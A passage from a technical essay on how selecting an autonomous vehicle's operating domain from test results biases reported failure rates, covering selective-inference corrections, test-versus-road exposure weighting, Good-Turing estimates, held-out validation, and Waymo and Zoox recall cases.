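The failure rate in the 64 excluded cells is biased in the opposite direction. All of the campaign's roughly 100 failures fall in those cells, so the system appears to fail there 3.1% of the time. An engineer who compares 0% inside the boundary with 3.1% outside could easily conclude that the boundary follows a real difference in road conditions.

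### When some cells really are worse

Cells with equal failure rates are an extreme case, and excluding cells works better when some have higher failure rates than others. Suppose the vehicle fails 0.1% of the time in half the cells and 5% of the time in the other half. A good cell passes with probability 0.999^50 = 0.951 and a bad one with probability 0.95^50 = 0.077. The developer therefore approves about 47.6 good cells and 3.8 bad ones. Together these cells have about 2,570 runs without a failure, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.12% on the failure rate.

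The true rate in the approved cells, if the vehicle meets each of them equally often, is

(47.6 × 0.1% + 3.8 × 5%) / 51.4 ≈ 0.47%

The failure rate averages 2.55% over the whole grid, so the exclusions cut it by a factor of more than five, and the developer was right to make them. But the developer still reports a bound that is only a quarter of the true rate. The three or four bad cells that passed by chance account for 80% of the remaining failures.

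If the bad half of the cells fails much more often, the bias almost vanishes. At a failure rate of 20%, a bad cell has about one chance in 70,000 of passing all 50 runs, so the developer excludes practically all the bad cells.

| True failure rates in the 100 cells | Cells approved | Clean runs | Apparent 95% bound | True rate, approved cells | True rate, whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2% | 36 | 1,800 | 0.17% | 2% | 2% |
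| Half 0.1%, half 5% | 51 | 2,570 | 0.12% | 0.47% | 2.55% |
| Half 0.1%, half 20% | 48 | 2,380 | 0.13% | 0.10% | 10.05% |

An assessor who sees only the finished domain sees little difference between the three cases. Each has a few dozen cells, about 2,000 clean runs and a bound on the failure rate slightly above 0.1%.

### The winner's curse

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. People who pick a candidate because it had the best result tend to pick one that was lucky as well as good, and the luck does not carry over to the next measurement.

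Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured how selecting a result after seeing the data affects an ordinary confidence interval. They simulated 100 candidates, each with one noisy measurement of a true value of zero, and put a 90% confidence interval around the highest measurement. Such an interval should contain the true value in 90% of repetitions, but it did so in only 0.85% of 2,000. A direct calculation gives a similar figure. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side, so it contains zero only if all 100 measurements are below 1.645 standard errors. Each measurement has a 95% chance of that, so all 100 together have a chance of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

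Another of their simulations is more like drawing an operating domain. A regression tree splits data by a condition, such as speed above or below 50 km/h, at the point that best separates high outcomes from low ones. (Cluitmans's monitors used decision trees, which work in a similar way.) Neufeld and her co-authors gave the algorithm 200 observations with 20 recorded conditions, none of which affected the outcome. The tree split the data once, and they calculated a 90% interval for the average on the side with the higher observed average. The interval contained the true average in 35.8% of the simulated datasets.

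Both problems went away when the true differences were large. With one candidate seven standard errors above the others, the ordinary interval for the winner contained the true value 88.8% of the time. With a true difference of four standard deviations between the regions, the tree's interval contained it 91.0% of the time. Neufeld and colleagues explain that with a strong signal the procedure picks the true winner almost every time, so picking it after seeing the data is nearly the same as naming it in advance.

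The bias is therefore worst when the cells hardly differ, because it is then mostly luck which cells pass and which fail. A developer that has already repaired the obvious faults and excluded the obviously dangerous conditions may well be left with cells that resemble one another. Further exclusions would then mostly remove unlucky cells, which improves the test record but not the vehicle.

The size of the error also depends on the number of cells. With N identical cells and n runs in each, the developer approves N(1 − p)^n cells on average, and the true failure rate exceeds the pooled bound by a factor of

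N · n · p · (1 − p)^n / 3

This factor is largest, at roughly N/8, when p is about 1/n. The 2% rate with 50 runs per cell is therefore close to the worst case. At a shared rate of 0.1%, most cells would pass and the true rate would be only 1.6 times the bound. Running more tests in each cell does not remove the worst case. With 300 runs per cell, the bound is again twelve times too low if the shared rate is 0.33%. A finer grid increases the possible error, and with 1,000 cells the bound can be about 120 times too low.

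Repeating the whole exercise would not expose the error. If a second team tested the equal-cell grid from scratch and applied the same rule, it would approve about 36 cells, of which only about 13 would be on the first team's list, and it would report almost the same bound. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) studies the general problem. In its basic model, an analyst reports the highest result from many candidate analyses, each of which would be unbiased if chosen in advance. With a true value of zero, 100 observations per candidate and 2,981 candidates, the reported result averages 0.354. It varies between studies only a third as much as the result of an analysis fixed in advance, although two studies have only one chance in 2,981 of picking the same candidate. Biau concludes that independent studies can agree without being close to the truth. An authority should be equally wary of similar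 clean records from several applicants who used the same method.

### Estimating the bias from the excluded cells

A developer that keeps the logs of its excluded cells can estimate the bias without running another test. A cell with failure rate p has a chance of (1 − p)^50 of no failures in 50 runs, and a chance of 50p(1 − p)^49 of exactly one. The chance of one failure is thus about 50p times the chance of none. Adding this up over the grid gives

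average true rate of approved cells ≈ (cells with exactly one failure) / (50 × cells with none)

In the equal-cell grid, about 37 cells have exactly one failure and 36 have none, so the formula gives about 2%. In the grid with rates of 0.1% and 5%, about 12.5 cells have one failure and 51.4 have none, so the formula gives 0.49%, close to the true rate of 0.47%.

The same calculation works for the team with 120 cells and 30 runs in each, which saw failures in 14 cells. If ten of the 14 had a single failure, then before any repairs the 106 clean cells would have had an average failure rate of about 10/(30 × 106), or 0.31%. Their 3,180 clean runs seem to give a bound of 0.09%. With a dozen one-failure cells, the formula's estimate can easily be off by 30% in either direction, and it can't identify the bad cells among those that passed. But it needs no further tests, and an assessor can apply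 it as long as the developer hands over the results for all the cells it tested.

Medical statisticians have a more elaborate method of this kind for trials in which researchers search the data for a group of patients whom a treatment helps or harms. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, start from a fixed list of candidate groups. Two patient measurements with four cut-off points each give at most 136 candidates. They reweight the patients at random many times, repeat the selection each time, and record how far the selected group's result exceeds that group's result in the full data. They subtract the average excess as an estimate of the optimism that the search added.

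Resampling the test results to correct for this bias works better for measurements that vary smoothly than for clean test records. Suppose the developer of the equal-cell grid resamples the 50 results in each cell and repeats the approval. A cell with one failure in 50 has an observed failure rate of 2% and comes up clean in 36% of the resamples, so the method detects some of the bias. But a cell with no failures comes up clean every time, because there is no failure to draw, and its estimated failure rate stays at zero. An average resample approves about 53 cells, whose failure rate in the original tests is 0.73%. The correction would therefore raise the estimate from zero to 0.73%, a little over a third of the true 2%.

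### Bounds that hold for every possible domain

A developer can also widen its bounds until they hold for all the cells at once, so they stay valid whichever cells it picks. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of cells. For 100 cells, the 0.05 in the derivation of the rule of three becomes 0.0005, and since ln 0.0005 ≈ −7.6, the bound is about 7.6/n instead of 3/n.

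To show a failure rate below 0.1% in a cell, the developer therefore needs about 7,600 failure-free runs instead of 3,000. Over 100 cells, that is 760,000 runs instead of 300,000. The number of runs needed per cell grows slowly with the size of the grid, reaching 9,900 for 1,000 cells. With 50 failure-free runs in one cell of a 100-cell grid, the corrected upper bound on the failure rate is 14% instead of 5.8%.

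Those are bounds for single cells. A bound for the approved domain has to be looser, because the developer could have ended up with any of the 2^100 subsets of the 100 cells. Dividing the 5% error probability by 2^100 and solving for the failure rate with 1,800 clean runs gives a bound of about 4%. This is 24 times the 0.17% from the rule of three, but it holds, since the true rate is 2%. In the grid with rates of 0.1% and 5%, the same correction gives 2.8%, which also holds but is six times the true rate. With this bound, the developer can hardly show that its exclusions helped, although they cut the failure rate by a factor of five.

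The correction for choosing the boundary after the tests is much smaller if the developer gives up some of its freedom to choose. *Inference post region selection* (Bontemps, Bachoc and Neuvial, 2025) considers data laid out along one dimension, such as speed or temperature, from which an analyst may select any unbroken stretch. Neighbouring stretches share most of their data, so their errors rise and fall together and the correction can be smaller. If the analyst may choose any stretch covering at least a tenth of the range, a 95% interval must extend 3.82 standard errors to either side instead of the usual 1.96. Restoring the original width takes nearly four times as much data, an increase that Bontemps and colleagues call relatively small. They extend the method to boxes in several dimensions, the form most written operating domains take. The method assumes that the noise is equally large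 everywhere and that averages follow a bell curve, and neither assumption fits pass-or-fail results well when failures are rare.

Li and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning*, restrict the choice differently. They rank patients by a score that does not depend on the trial results, and the researcher chooses only how far down the ranking to go. One of their examples is a trial of a synthetic oestrogen against late-stage prostate cancer. Patients on the highest dose survived on average 0.3 months less than those on a placebo, and researchers have searched the data ever since for a subgroup that benefited. Li and Imai calculate lower limits on the benefit that hold for every cut-off at once, and recommend the cut-off with the highest lower limit, not the highest estimate.

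For a vehicle, the ranking could be an engineer's ordering of the 100 cells from easiest to hardest, written down before the tests. The developer would then have 100 possible domains to choose from, and it could not leave out a cell with failures while including a harder cell without any. If the system fails 2% of the time in every cell, the chance of seeing no failures in even the ten easiest cells is about one in 24,000.

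### Allowing for the selection itself

Another approach, which Neufeld and colleagues favour, is to calculate the interval given that the candidate won. If a measurement had to beat a runner-up at 2.5 to be reported, the calculation compares a reported value of 2.6 only with other values above 2.5, among which it is unremarkable. The interval barely changes if the winner is far ahead of the runner-up, but becomes extremely wide if the winner is only just ahead, and Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average width is infinite. The method also requires a formally stated selection rule, so it cannot be used if the engineers moved the boundary informally and kept no record.

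If a rule approves only cells with no test failures, every approved cell has the same record, whether its true failure rate is 0.1% or 50%. The record therefore gives no information about the rate, and the only upper bound that allows for the selection is 100%.

A looser rule leaves some information behind. Suppose the developer approves cells with at most one failure in 50 runs. A clean record is then a little better than approval required, and the bound for a clean cell is the value of p that satisfies

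(1 − p) / (1 + 49p) = 0.05

or 27.5%. That is still nearly five times the ordinary bound of 5.8%. If instead the rule allows up to five failures in 300 runs, a cell with none has passed with plenty to spare, and its bound rises only from 0.99% to 1.02%. A cell that scraped through with exactly five failures still gets no bound below 100%.

Neufeld and her co-authors describe ways to reduce this trade-off by adding random noise to the selection step, so that the choice uses less of the information in the data. In their simulations with regression trees, one such method gave narrower intervals than splitting the data, for choices of equal quality. Some of the alternatives need results that an analyst can divide into two independent parts, which is impossible with a single pass or failure. An analyst can divide the pooled count from a cell this way, but that amounts to splitting the runs.

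### Shrinking a domain without looking inside it

In *Chiseling*, Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025) describe a way to keep choosing without seeing the evidence that matters. They designed it mainly to find groups of patients who benefit from a drug, but it applies quite directly to driving.

A developer could finish its tests but keep the logs sealed, sorted by conditions. It starts with the whole intended domain. Its engineers expect trouble at high speed in heavy rain at night, so they exclude those conditions and open only those logs. If the failures cluster on roads with worn lane markings, they can next exclude worn markings in lighter rain and open those logs too. Each exclusion depends only on runs already outside the domain. When the engineers are satisfied, they open the remaining logs and count the failures, just as they would if they had chosen that domain before the tests.

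The count is fair because no run inside the boundary influenced where the boundary went. The engineers may choose the next cut with any machine-learning method, or on a hunch. They may test smaller and smaller domains and stop at the first that qualifies, if they divide the permitted error among the tests by a fixed rule. For pass-or-fail results, Cheng and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds exactly for any number of runs, if the runs are independent draws from one distribution. One version of the method produces only boxes, with an upper and a lower limit for each condition, which an engineer could copy into the description of an operating domain.

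If every cell in the grid fails 2% of the time, this procedure cannot produce the false record. The engineers might still cut the domain down to 36 cells, but when they opened the 1,800 runs inside it, they would find about 36 failures. They also don't need to correct for the 2^100 possible domains. If they test the final domain only once, they need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that its average failure rate is below 0.1%. With the correction, they would need about 72,000.

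With this method, the engineers cannot restore a condition once they have opened its logs, so the team that excluded 14 cells and restored nine after repairs would have had to run new tests on those nine. The engineers also need some idea of which conditions to exclude first, and without one they have to use up a share of the data to find out. Even so, the method makes better use of the data than splitting them. In one simulated trial with 1,500 participants, its best score, which rises with both the size of the group found and the benefit to it, was 38% higher than the best score from data splitting.

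The method helps only if failures follow a pattern. If the bad cells are scattered at random over the grid, opening one reveals nothing about the next, and the engineers can find out that a cell is bad only by opening it, which means giving it up. The results may also be hard to keep sealed. A simulator can store results that nobody has read, but on a real road the safety driver who takes over at a junction knows that the vehicle failed there, and the rest of the team probably knows by the end of the day.

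### Correct on average and wrong for the bad cells

Most of these guarantees hold on average over many repetitions, so a method can meet them and still fail in the cases that matter most. Neufeld and her co-authors show this with a simulation in which one candidate is truly the best, by four standard errors, and the others are all equal. They gave each candidate an interval with a Bonferroni correction. Across all repetitions, the selected candidate's interval contained the true value 98.3% of the time, above the intended 90%. It always contained the true value when the procedure selected the best candidate, but only 81.1% of the time when the procedure selected a wrong one. In those wrong selections, uncorrected intervals never contained the true value.

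A wrong candidate can be chosen only if chance has made its measurement unusually high, and its interval is centred on that measurement. An analyst who picks wrongly is therefore wrong about both which candidate is best and how good it is. The overall figure is impressive because in many repetitions the choice was right and the interval had little to correct.

Suppose the vehicle fails 0.1% of the time in 90 cells and 8% of the time in the other ten, and the developer again runs 50 tests in each and approves the cells with no failures. It approves about 86 of the good cells, and in roughly one campaign in seven it also approves at least one of the bad ones. Every approved cell gets the same bound, 5.8%. Across all approved cells the bound is correct more than 99% of the time, but it is false for every approved bad cell. The Bonferroni correction makes false bounds rarer by raising the bound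 to 14%, which is true for the bad cells here. The bound would still be false for any approved cell that fails 15% of the time, and such a cell passes all 50 tests about three times in 10,000.

Statisticians disagree about whether this matters. Neufeld and her co-authors think an interval should be right for whichever candidate the analyst picked, but they concede that this demand can be so strict that the data can hardly show anything, and that a guarantee over all repetitions may then be more realistic. An authority could reasonably want either guarantee. To judge a developer's method, it needs to know how often the method approves a bad cell, and the Bonferroni correction bounds that rate. To decide whether one junction should stay on the approved list, it needs a bound that holds given that the junction passed. If the rule approves only clean cells, the runs used for the approval cannot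 provide that bound.

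## Failures the tests never contained

A developer could list its conditions before testing, test inside them once, and still report a failure rate far below its vehicle's rate on the road. This happens when the tests contain a different mixture of conditions from later driving. Running new tests in the cells the team chose removes selection bias, but it repeats this error if the mixture stays the same.

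### Test frequencies and road frequencies

Divide a domain into K conditions, and let p_i be the probability that the vehicle fails when it meets condition i. Let t_i be the share of test runs that take place in that condition, and e_i its share of real driving. The t_i make up the test distribution and the e_i the exposure distribution. The two failure rates are

failure rate in the tests = t_1 · p_1 + t_2 · p_2 + … + t_K · p_K

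failure rate on the road = e_1 · p_1 + e_2 · p_2 + … + e_K · p_K

As the team adds runs, the observed rate approaches the first sum. The two sums differ by the total of (e_i − t_i) · p_i, which does not depend on the number of runs, so adding runs cannot shrink the gap.

Suppose road works make up 0.01% of a team's tests but 1% of the driving its vehicle will do. The vehicle fails in 10% of encounters with road works and 0.01% of other situations.

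| | Share of tests | Share of driving | Failure probability | Adds to test rate | Adds to road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road works | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 99.99% | 99% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0099% |
| Total | | | | 0.011% | 0.11% |

The vehicle fails ten times as often on the road as in the tests. Ten million test runs would produce about 1,100 failures and a 95% upper bound of 0.0116% on the failure rate, which is precise but nearly ten times too low for the road. The team would also repair the wrong things, because road works cause one failure in 11 during testing and ten in 11 on the road.

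In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock shows the same effect with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who shows it 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and a tester who reverses the numbers measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier would score 90.7% on a representative sample. Both testers measured correctly for their own samples, and either could have reached 90.7% by weighting the accuracies for cats and dogs by the real ratio.

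The road-works team can do this too if it knows both distributions. It counts each failure in road works 100 times, because road works are 100 times as common on the road as in the tests. In a million runs it would expect ten such failures, which count as 1,000, and about 100 others, which the same weighting reduces to 99. The total is 1,099 failures per million runs, or 0.11%.

With only 10,000 runs, however, the team would expect to meet road works just once, and there is about a 90% chance that its tests contain no failure there. In that case, the weighted estimate is near 0.01%. In most of the remaining cases, the tests contain one such failure, which counts as 100 and raises the estimate above 1%. Weighting corrects the average over many repetitions, but a team that has met road works once or not at all has almost no road-works data to weight.

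Both sums also assume that p_i is the same in the tests and on the road. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), uses "covariate shift" to mean a change in how often inputs occur while the right answer for each input stays the same. One of its examples is a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. If road works on a test track are tidier than real ones, p_i changes as well, and weighting cannot correct for that.

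### Thin cells, empty cells and missing words

A condition with few test runs is the easiest of these gaps to handle. If a condition makes up 1% of driving and the vehicle has completed 30 runs in it without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate there is about 10%, so the condition could add up to 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate on the road. With 300 failure-free runs, it could add up to 0.01 points.

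A listed cell with no runs could add its whole share of driving, here one percentage point, to the failure rate, because the vehicle might fail there every time. An assessor can at least find such cells by looking for zeros in the grid. But a developer that approves every cell without a recorded failure will automatically approve the empty ones, and will be more likely to approve an unsafe cell if it has few runs. A vehicle that fails 10% of the time in a cell has one chance in 200 of completing 50 clean runs there, but a 59% chance of completing five. Christensen and colleagues draw their boundary around dense records, which excludes cells with few or no runs but doesn't show that the dense ones are safe.

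Some conditions have no cell because nobody thought to describe them. If a team records only weather, light, road type and speed, runs past a school bus on a dry afternoon go into the same cell as runs without a bus. The cell may hold thousands of runs and look thoroughly tested. If 0.1% of those runs involve a bus and the vehicle fails in half of the runs that do, these failures add 0.05 percentage points to the cell's failure rate, and the count doesn't show that they involved buses.

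Hodge and colleagues use a detector for European traffic signs to distinguish the edge of a domain from the gaps inside it. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. The detector may also fail to recognise a European sign, which is inside the domain, if the sign appears in only a few training images. Training can fail even when there are enough images of a sign. Hodge and colleagues add that developers often assume their training, test and operating data all come from one distribution. If the test images come from the same drives as the training images, a sign that is rare in one set will be rare in the other, so the tests will be weakest on the same signs as the detector. Some data are also too dangerous or too expensive to collect, so fires and floods are missing from both sets.

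The international standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise without any component breaking. Such a hazard can come from a functional insufficiency, meaning that the car lacks the performance a situation demands or that its designers specified the wrong behaviour for that situation. The standard sorts scenarios into four groups by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers handle the known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use, and then test whether the change worked.

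Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder, because nobody can write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of. Developers can only search for them, for example with randomised simulations, long road trials and monitoring after release. Under the standard, they must argue that the group is small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. An empty cell is a known gap, since the team can see that it has not tested there. The school bus hidden among ordinary afternoon runs belongs to the unknown group until someone connects the failures with buses.

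### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Statisticians can estimate one thing about the types of event missing from a log, which is the probability that the next observation will be one of them. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the share of observations whose type has occurred exactly once. Suppose a team logs 50 encounters with unusual vehicles: 20 school buses, 14 ambulances, eight fire engines, four street sweepers, two funeral processions, one horse-drawn carriage and one combine harvester. The carriage and the harvester each occurred once, so the team estimates a 2/50, or 4%, chance that its next encounter with an unusual vehicle will be of a type missing from the log.

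We can see why by removing one observation from the log. Its type still appears among the other 49 unless the observation was the carriage or the harvester. So in two cases out of 50, the removed observation would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. The next encounter on the road compares to the 50 logged observations in almost the same way as the removed one compares to the other 49.

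The estimate also limits how much the unseen types are likely to matter, because a failure probability cannot exceed 100%. If unusual vehicles turn up in 0.5% of journeys, unseen types turn up in about 0.02% of journeys. Even if the driving system failed every time it met one, its failure rate would rise by about 0.02 percentage points, although that is nearly twice the total rate that the road-works team measured in its tests.

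The argument works only if the observations are independent draws from the same distribution as later driving. Test campaigns rarely meet this condition. If a team runs exactly 30 tests in each of 120 cells, no cell has a single run, so the formula gives an estimate of zero only because of the test plan. The team needs a log of ordinary driving, and it should count a parade with 12 carriages as one encounter.

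The result also depends on how finely the team sorts its observations. If it divides the 20 school buses by light pattern and the direction from which the car approached, several combinations may occur only once. Four more single observations would raise the estimate from 4% to 12%. Both figures are correct for the categories used, but a team that does not know light patterns matter will calculate the lower one.

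The estimate is also rough when counts are small. It can be zero even if the team has not seen every type, since a type that makes up 0.1% of encounters has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 of them. The estimate does not show what the missing types are or how dangerous they would be.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Robotaxi recalls show what such gaps look like in service. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes manufacturers' recall reports, which explain what went wrong and what the company changed. The robotaxi reports, from Waymo and Zoox, contain neither a full description of the operating domain nor a test plan. They also don't show that either company inferred its domain from test results, so the recalls are evidence about missing conditions and not about circularity.

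Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights could set off again before the bus had finished its stop. Waymo had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove past the bus.

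By SAE's definition, stopped school buses were almost certainly inside the domain, because Waymo had designed its cars to deal with them. It is much harder to establish whether Waymo's tests covered the failure. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for its domain in each area, the number of stopped buses each car had met, whether the cars were inside the domain during the incidents, and every relevant test and simulation. NHTSA asked similar questions in a separate investigation of school zones, but the answers about the domain and testing are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

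The cars had certainly met many school buses. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, it noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. In January 2026, the company's chief safety officer claimed "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). So a cell labelled "stopped school bus" would have been one of the fuller cells for unusual situations.

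But any encounters before the August release tested different software. Road data from the weeks just before the release would have included few stopped buses, because most schools were on holiday for much of the summer. Waymo could have replayed older recordings or simulated the encounters, but does not say in the recall report whether it did. The failure also depended on whether the software had calculated that it was blocking the bus, a condition that no catalogue of weather, roads and traffic includes. A team could have run hundreds of tests with stopped buses without producing that condition.

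Waymo's remedy was a software update, which it installed in every car between 5 and 17 November after what it calls successful validation. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, then told the company that it had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which assured the district that the updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update.

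School Transportation News reports that in early December Austin ISD lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses of different makes for a four-hour session with two cars, and that two or three more violations followed. Waymo told The Independent that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". It may have had too little of this data before, although a company would also collect it to check a repair. The session was too short to show that a repair worked. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week, against thousands of encounters across the country, so the failure rate was probably already well below 1%. Even 240 clean runs, one a minute for four hours, would only put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate.

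On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading pupils. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The morning was clear and dry and the speed limit was 35 mph, so a team that sorts its runs by weather, light and speed would have put this one among the easiest.

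Education Week reports that the district had documented 23 such incidents by late January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo completed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, though Waymo said it had received no citations since March. The label "stopped school bus" had covered several different problems, and the August software change explains only some of them.

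### Flooded roads and heavy smoke

Waymo first responded to a flood incident by narrowing its cars' approved domain. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, in San Antonio according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. That day, Waymo "modified the approved scope of operation" to exclude additional conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and map changes. It later recalled its whole driverless fleet, and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

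Waymo had to exclude this situation, so its cars had evidently been free to drive in it until then. The word "additional" implies that the company already kept them away from some other flood risks. Waymo does not mention earlier tests in the report. The software detected the water, so its developers had presumably prepared for floods to some extent. But the defect occurred on higher-speed roads, where a car might slow down without stopping. A team could test flooded streets at low speed and fast roads in the dry without ever testing a flooded fast road.

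In the sum, a software repair lowers p_i, the chance of failing in a flood, while a narrower domain lowers e_i, the share of driving done in floods. Narrowing the domain helps only as far as Waymo can predict where floods will be. Waymo excluded times and places with a raised risk of flooding, not just the road where the failure happened, as a precaution based on a known mechanism.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, used both remedies after an incident on 20 June 2026. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (NHTSA, 2026), an unoccupied vehicle drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not yet marked off with cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed out under remote guidance. Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles running the software. It first strengthened its "existing operational measures" for avoiding active fires, then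 on 15 July released an update to improve how the software detects and responds to heavy smoke. The company had reported the event to NHTSA within five days, as its federal exemption requires.

It is less clear whether the smoke was inside Zoox's domain. The company says the update enhances an existing capability, so it had designed the vehicle to handle smoke in some way. But it was also trying to keep its vehicles away from fires, which suggests it did not intend them to drive through one. The distinction makes little difference if a vehicle fails to notice the smoke, because it can't leave conditions it has not recognised. Zoox does not say in the report whether it had tested smoke of this density.

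After reviewing its records, Zoox concluded that this was "the only event of this kind" it had experienced. That is some evidence that such events are rare for a fleet of about 100 vehicles. By Good-Turing reasoning, though, an event type seen only once also suggests that there are others the fleet has not yet encountered, and a larger fleet will encounter them sooner.

In an open letter to developers on 8 July, eight days before Zoox filed its recall, NHTSA (2026) described a pattern of driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", a term ISO 21448 also uses.

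The agency gave no figures for how often vehicles meet emergency scenes (e_i) or how often they fail there (p_i). It did not mention operating domains or earlier tests. A fire engine can appear on any street, so no developer can keep emergencies out of its domain by redrawing a map. NHTSA told developers to focus their resources on fixing the problem and promised to meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions. In effect, it was asking them to lower p_i, because they could do little about e_i.

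### Writing the frequencies into the domain

Most descriptions of an operating domain omit e_i. They list permitted values, so an assessor learns that the vehicle may drive in heavy rain but not whether it will do so for one hour in 20 or one in 2,000. Koopman and Fratrik recommend including the expected distribution of what the vehicle will meet, and marking rare conditions that are still in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. The team then knows which rare conditions it has to test on purpose.

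Wiesbrock goes further and defines the domain as a probability distribution, using automatic trains as the main example. Engineers start with an ontology, a structured list of everything the system may meet and how those things relate, and attach a probability to each option. The options depend on one another. For example, snow is more likely in winter. A full table of how likely each option is given all the others would quickly become too large to maintain, so Wiesbrock asks engineers only for the overall frequency of each option and a formula for each important dependence. An algorithm then works out a joint distribution that fits them.

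If the road-works team drew its tests from this distribution, about 100 of its 10,000 runs would involve road works instead of one, and it would expect 11 failures in total. With its original mixture, it has a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures, and it could then claim an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, just over a quarter of the true rate. Engineers can also use the distribution to recalculate old results. If they move the same vehicle to a rainier city, they can keep the failure rates they measured in each condition and change the weights, as long as they have enough runs in rain.

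*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies similar weights to the classifiers inside such systems. It defines reliability as the probability of misclassifying a random input in actual use, and combines the operational profile, a description of how the software will be used, with evidence on how well the classifier copes with small changes to its inputs. The paper distinguishes this from debug testing, in which testers try to find as many failures as possible. Failures found by deliberately searching for weaknesses are valuable, but nobody can calculate a road failure rate from them without knowing how often the conditions that cause them occur.

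Representative sampling works poorly for rare conditions, a drawback that Wiesbrock's example of dogs and cats does not show. A condition that makes up one kilometre in a million will hardly appear in any affordable sample, however accurate the model. If a crash in that condition would be deadly, the team has to test it far more often than it occurs and then weight the results, which requires a reliable estimate of its real frequency. Any error in that estimate also makes the calculated failure rate wrong. If the road-works team believed that road works made up 0.1% of driving instead of 1%, it would calculate a failure rate of 0.02% instead of 0.11%, even if it knew exactly how the vehicle performs in each condition.

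A probabilistic model also cannot supply a condition that its builders left out. Tests are drawn only from the conditions the model lists, so a missing condition has a probability of zero and never appears. Wiesbrock suggests comparing the model with statistics from real operation, which would expose wrong frequencies for the listed conditions. To find the missing ones, somebody has to go through logs of ordinary driving and name each kind of encounter that does not fit the list. The number of those names that occur only once then gives a rough estimate of how much of what happens on the road the list still omits.

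## Checking the boundary on held-out data

A developer that wants to choose its boundary freely and still report an honest failure rate can keep some of its runs out of the choice. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the runs into two parts before anyone looks at the results.
2. Draw the boundary on one part, by any method.
3. Freeze the boundary, the software and the pass criterion.
4. Open the other part, and count the runs inside the boundary and the failures among them.
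5. Report the failure rate and its upper bound, whatever they are.

In step 2 the engineers can fit a classifier, follow a hunch or compare a million candidate domains, and they need no correction for that search. Any chance results that got a cell approved are in the boundary data. The held-out results also vary by chance, but that variation had no influence on the boundary. Biau proves more generally that a result from fresh data is no more likely to mislead than it would be for the worst candidate if the analyst had named that candidate in advance.

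In the 100-cell grid where the vehicle fails 2% of the time in every cell, another 1,800 runs in the approved cells would produce about 36 failures. The upper bound on the failure rate, calculated from these new runs alone, would be about 2.6% instead of 0.17%. Far fewer runs would probably expose the error, because a vehicle with a 2% failure rate has less than a 2% chance of completing 200 runs without a failure.

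The developer can also check the boundary without any new driving by splitting the 50 runs in each cell. With 25 runs per cell to draw the boundary, about 60 cells pass, and the other 25 runs in each of them contain about 30 failures in 1,500 runs. But using fewer runs makes the boundary worse. In the grid where half the cells fail 0.1% of the time and half fail 5%, 25 runs let in about 14 bad cells instead of four, so the true failure rate in the approved domain is 1.2% instead of 0.47%. If the developer can do new runs, it is better to use all the old ones to draw the boundary.

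Held-out runs also give a valid bound on the failure rate of a single cell that passed, which the boundary data could not. Neufeld and colleagues list data splitting as one method for doing this. A cell with an 8% failure rate has a 1.5% chance of passing all 50 runs, and if it does, it has the same chance of passing 50 held-out runs.

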